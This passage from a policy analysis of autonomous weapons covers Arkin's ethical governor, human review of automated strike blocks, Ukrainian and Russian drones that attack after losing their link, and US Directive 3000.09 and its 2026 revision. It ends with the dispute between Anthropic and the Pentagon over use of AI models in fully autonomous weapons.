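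Schmitt defends autonomous weapons but does not think a built-in check is sufficient. He argues that the law requires an army to send a surveillance drone first if it can spare one and doing so would improve identification. He also says that an army may not use an autonomous weapon where another available system would achieve the same aim with less harm to civilians, unless using that system would seriously endanger its operator. The ICRC says much the same. By this reasoning, a commander may have a duty to use a good automated block where one is available, but using it does not fulfil the commander's other duties.

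#### Recognizing who is protected

A governor can block an attack on a surrendering soldier only if it receives information that the soldier is surrendering. Arkin's algorithm blocks the attack if a target has surrendered or is wounded, and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. Neither of the two published demonstrations of the governor tests that step.

Heller argues that recognizing surrender is a matter of classifying what one sees. The ICRC's position implies that the signs are less settled. France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. A sensor may be unable to distinguish a soldier bending to put down a rifle from one about to raise it. Wounds are even harder to recognize, because an unconscious man makes no gesture, and from above he may resemble a sniper lying in wait.

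Some civilians are equally hard to classify. Heller concedes that human judgement is necessary in certain cases, such as two boys playing with toy guns. The ICRC's example is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he wants to sell them, he keeps his protection from attack, but if he means to help the enemy, he loses it for as long as he takes part in hostilities. The two thefts might look identical on video. A person could misjudge them too, but could also ask a local commander what is known about the thief, or decide to wait.

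The problem is much smaller for tanks and warships because they do not surrender or change sides, although their crews may. This is why the ICRC recommends a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and limits the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) repeats both proposals.

Mathematical proof cannot close this gap. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, checked a related program, in which a robot on a grid of 25 squares tries to keep two people from walking into a hole. They proved that if the robot believes a person is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, it will never come to believe that the person has fallen in. They could not prove that nobody falls in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. The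 proof also covers only the robot's beliefs, so a similar proof for a governor could establish that it never permits an attack on anything it has classified as a hospital, but would not protect a hospital it had classified as a barracks.

The governor's rules are at least easy to inspect. Arkin and colleagues kept machine learning out of the ethical components, apart from an "ethical adaptor" that may change the explicit rules between missions but not during one. But the recognition software that supplies the inputs to those rules may still be opaque. The ICRC regards a weapon as indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot understand, predict or explain what it does, and having readable rules at the end of the process would not solve that problem.

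#### Who answers for a mistake

Both Arkin and his critics accept that a machine cannot stand trial. As Arkin and colleagues summarize him, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that somebody must be responsible for a war crime, and that blaming a commander for what a fully autonomous robot did would be unjust. They say Peter Asaro raised a similar worry about losing track of responsibility in a 2007 talk. Arkin and colleagues respond with the advisor, which records who wrote the rules, who approved the mission and who overrode a refusal.

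Such a record would help investigators, but it only partly resolves Sparrow's objection. An operator could fairly be held responsible for sending the drone to a town full of civilians, or for releasing a blocked attack when the screen showed which rule it broke. But an operator who followed every step could not have foreseen or prevented the drone mistaking an ambulance for an armoured car, despite having signed for the attack. The fault in that case may lie with the developers, or with the commander who accepted the weapon after poor tests. The governor's approval would never be a defence for people who relied on it without good reason. Schmitt agrees that anyone who launches an autonomous weapon into a situation where excessive harm is likely has broken the law, even though the weapon picked the target.

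Heller attributes a different argument to Asaro and others, that a person must always take part in the decision to kill because only a person can choose not to kill. This goes beyond the law, which does not require soldiers to spare an enemy they may lawfully attack. But Arkin's design does remove the possibility of mercy unless an operator is watching and presses stop, because an order obliges the robot to fire.

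### Judgements made in advance

The main reply to these objections is that people can make the necessary judgements before launching the weapon. Schmitt suggests that a person could decide how much collateral damage is acceptable for destroying one tank, and program that figure as a limit. The limit should be very conservative, since nobody knows the exact circumstances yet, and operators should be able to change it as the war develops. The software might raise it for a tank within a large formation, or lower it for one driving away from the front. People could set the acceptable degree of doubt about a target in the same way. Schmitt thinks the law requires both humans and machines to make reasonable decisions, not perfect ones.

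Arkin's table of importance and damage is an early version of this. One person rated the mission's importance as 2, another decided how much damage that rating permits, and the governor was used only to calculate the result.

The ICRC agrees that the legal assessment has to come before activation, because the user of an autonomous weapon takes no part afterwards. But the user must then be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. That is manageable for an anti-missile gun firing over empty sea, but a drone that searches a city for lorries to attack could make more kinds of strike than anyone can assess. The ICRC would therefore confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians.

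The two sides agree that a person may judge in advance, but disagree about how far ahead and how broadly. Schmitt's own examples suggest some caution. He notes that destroying a command post is worth much more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. A defensible limit of five civilian deaths could therefore become excessive within days, and the governor would keep applying it until someone changed it. It would also have enforced the fixed limits that Israeli officers described in Gaza.

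Advance judgement is most convincing when the target type is stable, civilians are absent and the permission expires soon. Under those limits, an automated block can reasonably serve as the last check on a decision people have already made. Without them, the software applies a general policy to cases nobody has considered, and the ICRC's objection seems right.

### One thousand proposed attacks

In a hypothetical example, an army combines an automated block with human review. Of 1,000 proposed attacks, 50 are unlawful. The block stops 90% of those and wrongly stops 8% of the lawful ones.

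| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Lawful | 76 | 874 | 950 |
| Total | 121 | 879 | 1,000 |

Suppose the software escalates only the 121 cases it stops. At 64 seconds each, the pace of the fastest reviewer in the earlier queue, reviewing them takes just over two hours, while reviewing 1,000 would take almost 18. But reviewers never see the five unlawful attacks that the software let through, so even careful review cannot prevent those attacks.

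They can increase it. Almost two thirds of the cases on their desk are lawful attacks that the block stopped by mistake, so reviewers soon learn that it is usually wrong, and some will start to release cases out of habit. If q is the share of unlawful attacks on the desk that they release, then:

unlawful attacks carried out = 5 + 45q

If q is 20%, nine more unlawful attacks go ahead, for a total of 14. The same reviewer might correctly release 80% of the lawful attacks, or about 61. The next table compares this with other arrangements.

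| Arrangement | Unlawful attacks carried out | Lawful attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| No block and no review | 50 | 0 |
| Block alone | 5 | 76 |
| One reviewer may release blocked attacks | 14 | 15 |
| Two reviewers must both agree to a release | 7 | 27 |
| Reviewers release everything | 50 | 0 |
| Stricter block alone (catches 98%, wrongly stops 20%) | 1 | 190 |
| Stricter block, one reviewer may release | 11 | 38 |
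| No releases, and a person also reviews the 879 | 1 | 120 |

The row for two reviewers assumes that their mistakes are independent. If both look at the same screen, the result will probably be closer to 14 than to 7. The last row assumes a reviewer who catches 80% of the unlawful attacks and rejects 5% of the lawful ones.

Adding a person can therefore make an army's record worse if that person can only release attacks the software has blocked. The single reviewer recovers 61 lawful attacks but also releases nine unlawful ones, which improves the record only if an unlawful attack counts less than about seven times as much as a lost lawful one. The law does not allow this trade-off, since no number of lawful attacks excuses an unlawful one.

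These figures do not show that the block satisfies the law. Five unlawful attacks still go ahead, and the table depends on somebody knowing which attacks are unlawful, which is what people have to judge. In a real system, these five would probably be mostly cases in which the block relied on bad information, such as a farm lorry labelled as a launcher or a school listed as a barracks in an old file.

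To catch cases like these, an army needs a reason to escalate that does not depend on the block's output. Checking a random 100 of the 879 would help to measure the error rate, but the sample would have less than an even chance of including any of the five. It would be better to have a person review every attack that is expected to harm civilians, every attack on people, and every target whose latest picture is more than a few days old, whether or not the software flags it. The person would need to see the original evidence to avoid repeating the block's mistake.

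An operator who thinks the gate was wrong to block a planned strike can propose the attack again with new evidence, such as a fresh image, and let the gate test it from the beginning instead of releasing it by hand. If operators keep having to do this because of the same rule, such as one that treats every cemetery as a protected area half a mile wide, somebody should correct the rule. Operators who release each case by hand will sooner or later release a strike that was blocked for a good reason.

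## Drones that attack after losing contact with the operator

A human reviewer can stop an attack only while the weapon can still receive the reviewer's decision. In Ukraine, both armies jam radio signals so heavily that pilots often lose contact with their drones before impact. What the drone does next depends on choices people made when they designed it, launched it or last saw its video feed.

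### How the link breaks

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) quadcopters, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. A jammer broadcasts strong radio noise on the frequencies that carry the video and the pilot's commands. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, Russia uses portable jammers to protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 metres and larger stations to cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones, and hills or buildings can block the signal.

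A portable jammer takes effect in the last seconds of a drone's flight, when the pilot most needs to steer. Operators told CSIS that missions with cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones usually succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, although highly skilled pilots typically manage 30 to 50%.

### Following a target or searching for one

With *terminal guidance*, software steers the drone through the last seconds of its attack. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a $50 to $100 module with a camera and a small computer. The pilot finds a truck on the screen and flips a switch to lock on, and a red square appears around the truck. One algorithm then tracks the truck while another flies the drone into it. If the pilot locks on from outside a jammer's range, the drone can finish the attack without its link to the pilot.

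A drone that continues its attack on a truck after losing contact with its operator is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the truck, usually less than a minute or two earlier. But the software may have very little information about what it is following. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes the Molniya, a cheap Russian aircraft made of foam and plywood. Its software follows a moving object that stands out from the background, without classifying it as a tank or anything else. It would presumably keep following a truck whose crew had climbed out with their hands up. If another vehicle passed close in front, the tracker might switch to that one.

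A *searching* drone has no such target at launch. The operator sets an area and the kinds of object to attack, and the drone attacks a match that no person has seen. The radar munition discussed earlier works this way, but a drone that searches with a camera has a harder task, because far more objects look like an army lorry than emit signals like those of an air-defence radar.

Drones that attack a target chosen by a person and drones that choose their own can use the same hardware, so inspecting the hardware alone would not show who chooses the target. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit the size of a bar of soap, recognizes infantry, civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, and can lock on from a kilometre away. Its developers want crews to be able to upload a mission that has the drone find and destroy targets in a given zone without any communication.

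Finding the way to a target, such as a factory, is a separate function from choosing it. Long-range Ukrainian drones compare the roads and rivers below with stored satellite pictures when satellite navigation fails, according to the defence ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026).

### What both armies have fielded

Terminal guidance spread quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it contracted that year. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* quotes the Institute for the Study of War, another Washington research group, which still thought in 2025 that neither side was using AI drones at scale. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use to 2025 for Ukrainian FPVs and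 2026 for longer-range drones. According to Bondar, every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone has basic homing software. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025.

The largest recent figure comes from a defence source who told Janes (2026), a military publisher, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months, most of them with "AI guidance and targeting". That phrase could cover both drones that follow a target the pilot chose and drones that find their own. Hornets are a small part of the drone war, since Ukraine's defence ministry counted 200,218 successful drone strikes of all kinds in June, according to The Kyiv Independent (2026).

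CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance, raises the success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. These figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the equipment, and not from a controlled comparison. CSIS also describes the improvement as "three to four times", which fits only the upper end of the 10–20% range. For the best pilots, the gain would be closer to double.

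If the figures are roughly right, the higher success rate affects civilians in two ways. At a 15% success rate, 100 hits take an average of about 667 drones, of which 567 fail. At 75%, they take about 133, of which 33 fail. Many failed drones crash harmlessly, but some come down on people nobody aimed at, so fewer failures are an advantage. Better guidance also makes the pilot's identification of targets more important, because if pilots lock on to 100 civilian vehicles by mistake, the drones will hit about 75 of them instead of 15.

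### Reports of drones that chose their own targets

There is much less evidence for drones that search for targets. The best-known early case is from Libya. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts described how forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops a year earlier. The panel named the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter, as one of the "lethal autonomous weapons systems" involved, and said these systems were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

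The panel's report described what the Kargu-2 could do, but did not identify anyone the drone had killed or establish that one had selected its target in a particular attack. Some news outlets nevertheless took the report to mean that a machine had autonomously killed people for the first time. The manufacturer, STM, said an operator had to press a button before the drone could attack. The report is good evidence that the weapon was in Libya, but it only weakly supports claims about how anyone used it.

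A second claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, who described a 2024 test in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). According to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, the company's drones flew to the front line in "Terminator Mode", with no video feed or other link, to attack everything they found in an area. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) adds that ten quadcopters took part near Bakhmut and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers, but treats the account as unconfirmed.

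Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat, because small Russian V2U attack drones recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem through which a pilot could steer them. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. Bondar takes this as a sign that they chose their own targets. However, V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 still carried mobile-network modems, so a person may have directed the attack in May.

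The most detailed case is a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Molniya flew towards a gas station, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Ukrainian officials told The New York Times that people had programmed the drone to reach the gas station, and that it then picked its exact target, most likely propane tanks (Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Bondar told the newspaper that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

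Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found drones with cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas. It seems fairly certain that nobody was flying them. But a drone that needs no radio could also be flying to fixed coordinates, so the claim that the drone chose a target depends mainly on its software, which Ukrainian experts say contained the types of object it had been trained to attack. The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article does not show the one that killed the three people.

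Even if the officials are right, people made the decision that endangered civilians most when they sent an armed drone to a gas station in a city. The drone then chose what to hit there. Unless the gas station was a military objective at the time, the attack would also have been unlawful if a pilot had watched the whole flight and aimed at the same tanks.

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that had autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska adds that some Russian designs can find and select targets without an operator, but this does not establish that the drones used against Kyiv did so.

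### What to do when the link drops

A drone that loses its link to the operator can return, loiter, abort or continue. Returning suits a reusable drone, but it may lead the enemy to the crew, and few crews want a one-way drone to come back with a live warhead. Loitering outside the jammed area may let the pilot regain the video and decide again, but it drains the battery and gives air defences more time. To abort safely, the drone must disarm itself or crash somewhere empty, and someone has to choose that place beforehand.

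A specification with only the instruction "continue on lost link" would allow a drone to do any of several things. The Ukrainian VGI-9 system has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area, so that the pilot can then look for a target. A drone that has locked on continues towards the target its pilot chose. A searching drone keeps looking for a match and attacks if it finds one, which may be something no person has seen.

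The civilian gates described earlier mostly stop an action when nobody answers. A drone locked onto a target is different because its pilot has already approved the attack, but that approval becomes outdated as the scene changes. The table uses invented speeds to show how far an ambulance driving at 50 kilometres an hour could travel after the pilot's last look, if the drone flies at 90.

| Situation | Time without contact | Distance the ambulance could cover |
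|---|---|---|
| Jammer cuts the link 300 metres from the target | 12 seconds | 170 metres |
| Pilot loses contact 1 kilometre away | 40 seconds | 560 metres |
| Pilot loses contact 3 kilometres away | 2 minutes | 1.7 kilometres |
| Drone searches alone for half an hour | 30 minutes | 25 kilometres |

In the first case, a pilot who has just looked at the surroundings can reasonably expect them to stay much the same, but in the last case, no one could have checked every road an ambulance might come from.

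A cautious rule would therefore forbid the drone to attack if the link fails before the pilot locks on to a target. If the link fails afterwards, the drone could finish the attack within a set number of seconds, but if the tracker lost the target, it would have to abort rather than look for another.

### Limits set before launch

A drone that searches for targets needs much tighter limits, because those limits are the only human control left once it is on its way. A crew might send one to look for army lorries along five kilometres of road for 30 minutes. In that time, the soldiers in one lorry could surrender, and an ambulance could arrive to treat a wounded man.

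| Limit | If the soldiers surrender | If an ambulance arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Target type: army lorries only | Does not help, because the lorry still matches | Helps if the software can tell an ambulance from a lorry, but not if it stops beside one |
| Area: five kilometres of road | Does not help inside the area | Helps only if ambulances do not use that road |
| Duration: 30 minutes | Protects them only after time runs out | The same, and a shorter search leaves less time for an ambulance to appear |
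| Number of attacks: one | Protects them if the drone has already attacked elsewhere | Prevents the same drone from striking again when help comes |
| Self-deactivation | Protects them only if it works before the attack | Also reduces the danger from an unexploded drone beside the road |
| Lost link: abort | Protects them if the link fails before the attack | Protects the ambulance in the same way |

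None of these limits stops an attack because someone surrenders, and a drone designed to work without a link could not use the last one. People can surrender to a drone when a pilot is watching. CSIS quotes a captured Russian soldier who had seen only drones on the battlefield until he gave himself up. With Kokhanovskyy's drones in "Terminator Mode", nobody would have seen raised hands. This is a strong reason to exclude people from the target types, as the ICRC recommends.

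A limit on the number of attacks per drone is also less effective when drones fly together. If six drones are each permitted one attack, the sixth may arrive several minutes after the first, at the same time as an ambulance. The crew should therefore set a limit for the whole group, but drones that cannot communicate with one another cannot reliably count the group's attacks. A simpler solution is to assign each drone its own stretch of road and have them all deactivate at the same time. Recent UN drafts propose some limits of this kind.

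As a further safeguard, onboard software could cancel an attack if the camera detects a medical emblem or raised hands. Kramer reports that some experts want to require AI in weapons because an ordinary shell cannot detect what it is about to hit. Such a check would be useful on a drone locked onto a target if it could only cancel the attack and never choose another target. It could still miss a dusty emblem in poor video, so it would not justify sending the drone where an ambulance is likely to be.

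### Is the link worth its risks?

The enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator, and pilots have become prime targets. Relying on the link also ties up pilots when Ukraine is short of people, while CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. The Strategist, an Australian defence publication, argues that terminal guidance makes drones harder to stop when they attack supply lines more than 100 kilometres behind the front. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such incentives will completely displace targeting by humans. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

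But most of these problems can be solved without a drone that chooses its own targets. Terminal guidance helps against jamming near the target, and a drone that loses satellite signals can navigate by matching the ground to stored pictures. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that no one can jam, although it adds weight and shortens their flight. Ukraine's Lyutyi drones have struck refineries deep inside Russia with operators steering the final approach mainly by hand, though officials would not say how the operators stay in contact with the drones.

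The military case for searching drones is strongest when a moving target is too far away or too well protected by jammers for any pilot to confirm it. A convoy a hundred kilometres behind the front may be such a target, but civilians probably drive on the same roads. Nearer the front there are fewer civilians and more friendly troops, often in vehicles of the same Soviet design as the enemy's. This may help explain why *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) describes full autonomy as hardly desirable militarily, even if technically possible.

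Using a drone that nobody can call back is easiest to justify when it searches for a distinctive military object, such as an air-defence launcher, for only a few minutes in a small area that the crew has recently found clear of civilians. An army that wants to search a public road for a convoy for half an hour should keep a link to the drone, even if it loses some drones to jamming, or hold off attacking until a pilot can see the convoy.

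## United States rules and the limits AI companies set

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. An American crew that wanted to send a drone to search a road for army lorries, with no link to its operator, would have to follow it. Because the directive is an internal policy, the department can change it without a vote in Congress, but the law requires it to tell the defence committees within 30 days.

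### What the directive asks of people

The directive's central requirement is that weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper, the US government called the word flexible because the right level can differ between weapons, battlefields, and even functions of one weapon (cited in a Congressional Research Service primer, 2026). According to the primer, the requirement applies to decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not mean that someone has to control it by hand.

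The directive therefore doesn't require a person in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase never appears in Pentagon policy. The Pentagon itself is confused about this. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department said it maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop". That can be true only if the loop includes the decision to launch, and by that definition every weapon has a person in the loop.

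A more useful rule requires a weapon to complete its attack within a period and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get the operator's input before continuing. This is sensible, but the US Department of Defense sets no maximum for the period or the area, so a commander who intends a six-hour search of a whole district can satisfy the rule.

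### Which weapons need senior approval

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Among other things, they check that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the expected surroundings requires a new review.

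Whether a weapon needs this review depends largely on who picks the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but every tank of a certain model does not. The table applies these definitions to weapons discussed earlier, as if the United States were buying them now.

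| Weapon or software | Likely category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a truck its pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Patriot or Phalanx firing automatically at incoming missiles | Operator-supervised defence | No |
| Harpy, searching for a type of radar | Autonomous | Yes |
| Drone searching a road for army lorries | Autonomous | Yes |
| Sentry gun that fires at people by itself | Autonomous | Yes |
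| Targeting software such as Maven | Not a weapon system | The directive doesn't apply |

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can depend on its crew's procedures as well as its design. A homing missile that locks on after launch still qualifies if those procedures maximize the chance that its seeker will detect only the chosen targets. With careless procedures, the same missile could home in on a target that nobody had selected.

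The exemption for Patriot and Phalanx covers defence against objects, not people, and only when the attack leaves little time or involves many missiles at once. This makes sense for a ship's crew with 50 seconds before a missile hits, but it also means that the kind of weapon behind the best-documented friendly-fire losses does not need the senior review. The directive still requires testing, training and clear displays for such weapons, all of which the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked.

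The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when that happens, and another requires annual reports on autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little publicly about which weapons have gone through the review, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers ever refuse one.

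Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks, and says the revision kept the basic substance of the 2012 version. That criticism is fair if one thinks some autonomous weapons should be illegal, since the directive bans none. But its procedure for catching badly tested weapons is stricter than critics sometimes suggest. Its largest gap is probably the one in the last row of the table. The directive does not cover targeting software, even though an officer can approve a strike because that software put a school on the list.

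### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomous weapons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline for the update and required a review every year. It calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for systems that are reliable, controllable and consistent with the chain of command. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and take corrective action "as needed", but does not specify how often anyone must check the system.

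Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary a week later to object to the pace. Gallego (2026) feared that rushed testing would cause friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily built weapon into causing an incident so that an American ally would close its bases or airspace to US forces.

The Pentagon's deadline for the update was 3 September. A Washington Examiner opinion article that week, *Trump's AI mandate*, still treated the update as pending. No revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 edition is the latest that outsiders can examine. The White House also ordered a classified annex to its memorandum, which may contain some of the important changes.

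Proposals for the revision differ mainly over the definitions. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that they should be updated rather than rewritten from scratch. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the Pentagon treat the chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. The House Armed Services Committee has moved in a similar direction. Its defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

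That would close the gap for targeting software, but a review designed for missiles would suit it poorly. A missile's targets and surroundings change slowly enough for three officials to approve them, whereas staff can change a planning program's data and purpose in an afternoon. The reviewers would have to approve limits on how people use the software, and someone would have to check later whether users kept to those limits.

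### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But the bill would also put the directive's review process into law and explain what human judgement requires.

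| In the Senate committee's text | In the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Human operators can supervise the weapon | Only for weapons in the "operator-supervised" category |
| A way to intervene or terminate | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
| Fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control | Failures must be unlikely and limited, but manual control is not required |
| Adequate monitoring data for controllers | Clear feedback on the system's status |
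| Records of the data and logic behind target selection | Technology that staff can audit, with no explicit duty to keep such records |
| A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Collection of data on each weapon after its first operational tests |
| No use of AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Not addressed |

The records and the repository look like the most valuable additions. A shared list of near misses would let crews learn of a fault like Patriot's misclassifications before it killed anyone. It would work only if units reported honestly, and an officer who expects blame for a near miss has a good reason not to report it.

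Supervision is harder to interpret. The committee mostly followed a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which calls for "continuous and rigorous human oversight" and requires personnel to "consistently monitor" any autonomous weapon they deploy (U.S. Senate, 2026). Nobody can monitor a drone when an enemy has jammed its link, so if the final law means this literally, it rules out the Harpy and much of what makes autonomy attractive to armed forces. If "supervision" includes setting limits before launch, the law adds little to the directive. Congress should define the term in the law, because otherwise the Pentagon will decide what it means.

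The committee also wants weapons to let people "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) traces this idea to a provision by Senator Mark Kelly. But responsibility does not guarantee control, because a commander can be legally responsible for a strike they had no means of stopping.

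The nuclear prohibition covers only the decision to launch or detonate. The committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Enforcement is also weak, because the committee relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that these weapons work against enemies who adapt, and the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

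The committee's approval did not make the bill law. The full Senate has to pass it and agree on one text with the House, and NOTUS reported in June that the bill had not reached the Senate floor. At the end of November, the Pentagon was still planning talks with Congress on a related part of the legislation, the powers of a new command for autonomous weapons.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Senate committee had recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced one on 30 September. A one-page memo of 30 November sets out the schedule (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027.

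A new command of this rank needs authorization from Congress. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't pass legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so work may go ahead on a narrower legal basis. The command's stated mission is to bring industry and the armed forces together to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers.

The mission statement does not specify who may approve an attack. If regional commanders keep that authority, the new command will mostly buy weapons, train crews and write doctrine. That work could still greatly affect human control. Whoever writes the default mission settings decides whether a drone that loses its link stops or keeps searching, and most crews will probably keep the defaults.

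### Two Army officers on what control means

*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions, and decide when and where to use them. Deveraux thinks the usual debate focuses far too much on the seconds after launch, and that the Pentagon's real problem is that it has detailed rules for developing these weapons but hardly any for using them.

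Deveraux proposes four elements to fill that gap. The Pentagon would train and certify the people who plan attacks with autonomous weapons. Before a launch, commanders would have to complete a proper planning process and use a checklist to set restrictions suited to the mission. Units would follow fixed procedures for reporting and investigating incidents, perhaps with a database like the one for aviation accidents. Deveraux also warns against keeping launch authority at needlessly high levels. In this account, certified staff already exercise the appropriate judgement in the legal planning of an attack.

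In *The End of the Loop*, Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard. DiNapoli agrees with Deveraux that talk of "the loop" confuses more than it explains. For example, the driver of a car with adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, but on the loop if it means keeping a distance from the vehicle in front. DiNapoli also objects that talk of "the loop" encourages officials to add a person at the end of a process instead of examining the earlier steps.

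DiNapoli, much like Deveraux, holds that control can come from several measures at different stages of a system's development and use. But DiNapoli's standard also covers the development of targets, where the directive leaves a gap, and a system can fail to meet the standard. DiNapoli argues that the Pentagon already applies something like this standard in practice, though in a disjointed way.

Suppose two officers launch identical drones to search the same road. One has seen the road on video within the hour and limits the search to ten minutes. The other uses a week-old file and allows three hours. If designing, tasking and deploying a weapon amounts to control, both officers have it. Deveraux would surely reject the second launch, but on the basis of the checklist, not the claim that people are always in control. DiNapoli's standard describes the difference directly, although it leaves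 the old problem of deciding how much control is enough. Deveraux's checklist would be easier for a captain to follow. The two proposals are more compatible than their slogans suggest, since the checklist can be a way to meet the standard.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disputed who sets limits on the military's use of AI. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, which had supplied its Claude models for classified work, refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

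In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove important for national defence, but said current models were not reliable enough to power them. The Pentagon answered that it did not want to use AI for such weapons, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. The dispute was therefore more about who could rule out such weapons than about any planned weapon.

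The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but an appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend a separate designation under another law. Both rulings were preliminary and concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, not how much human control a weapon needs.

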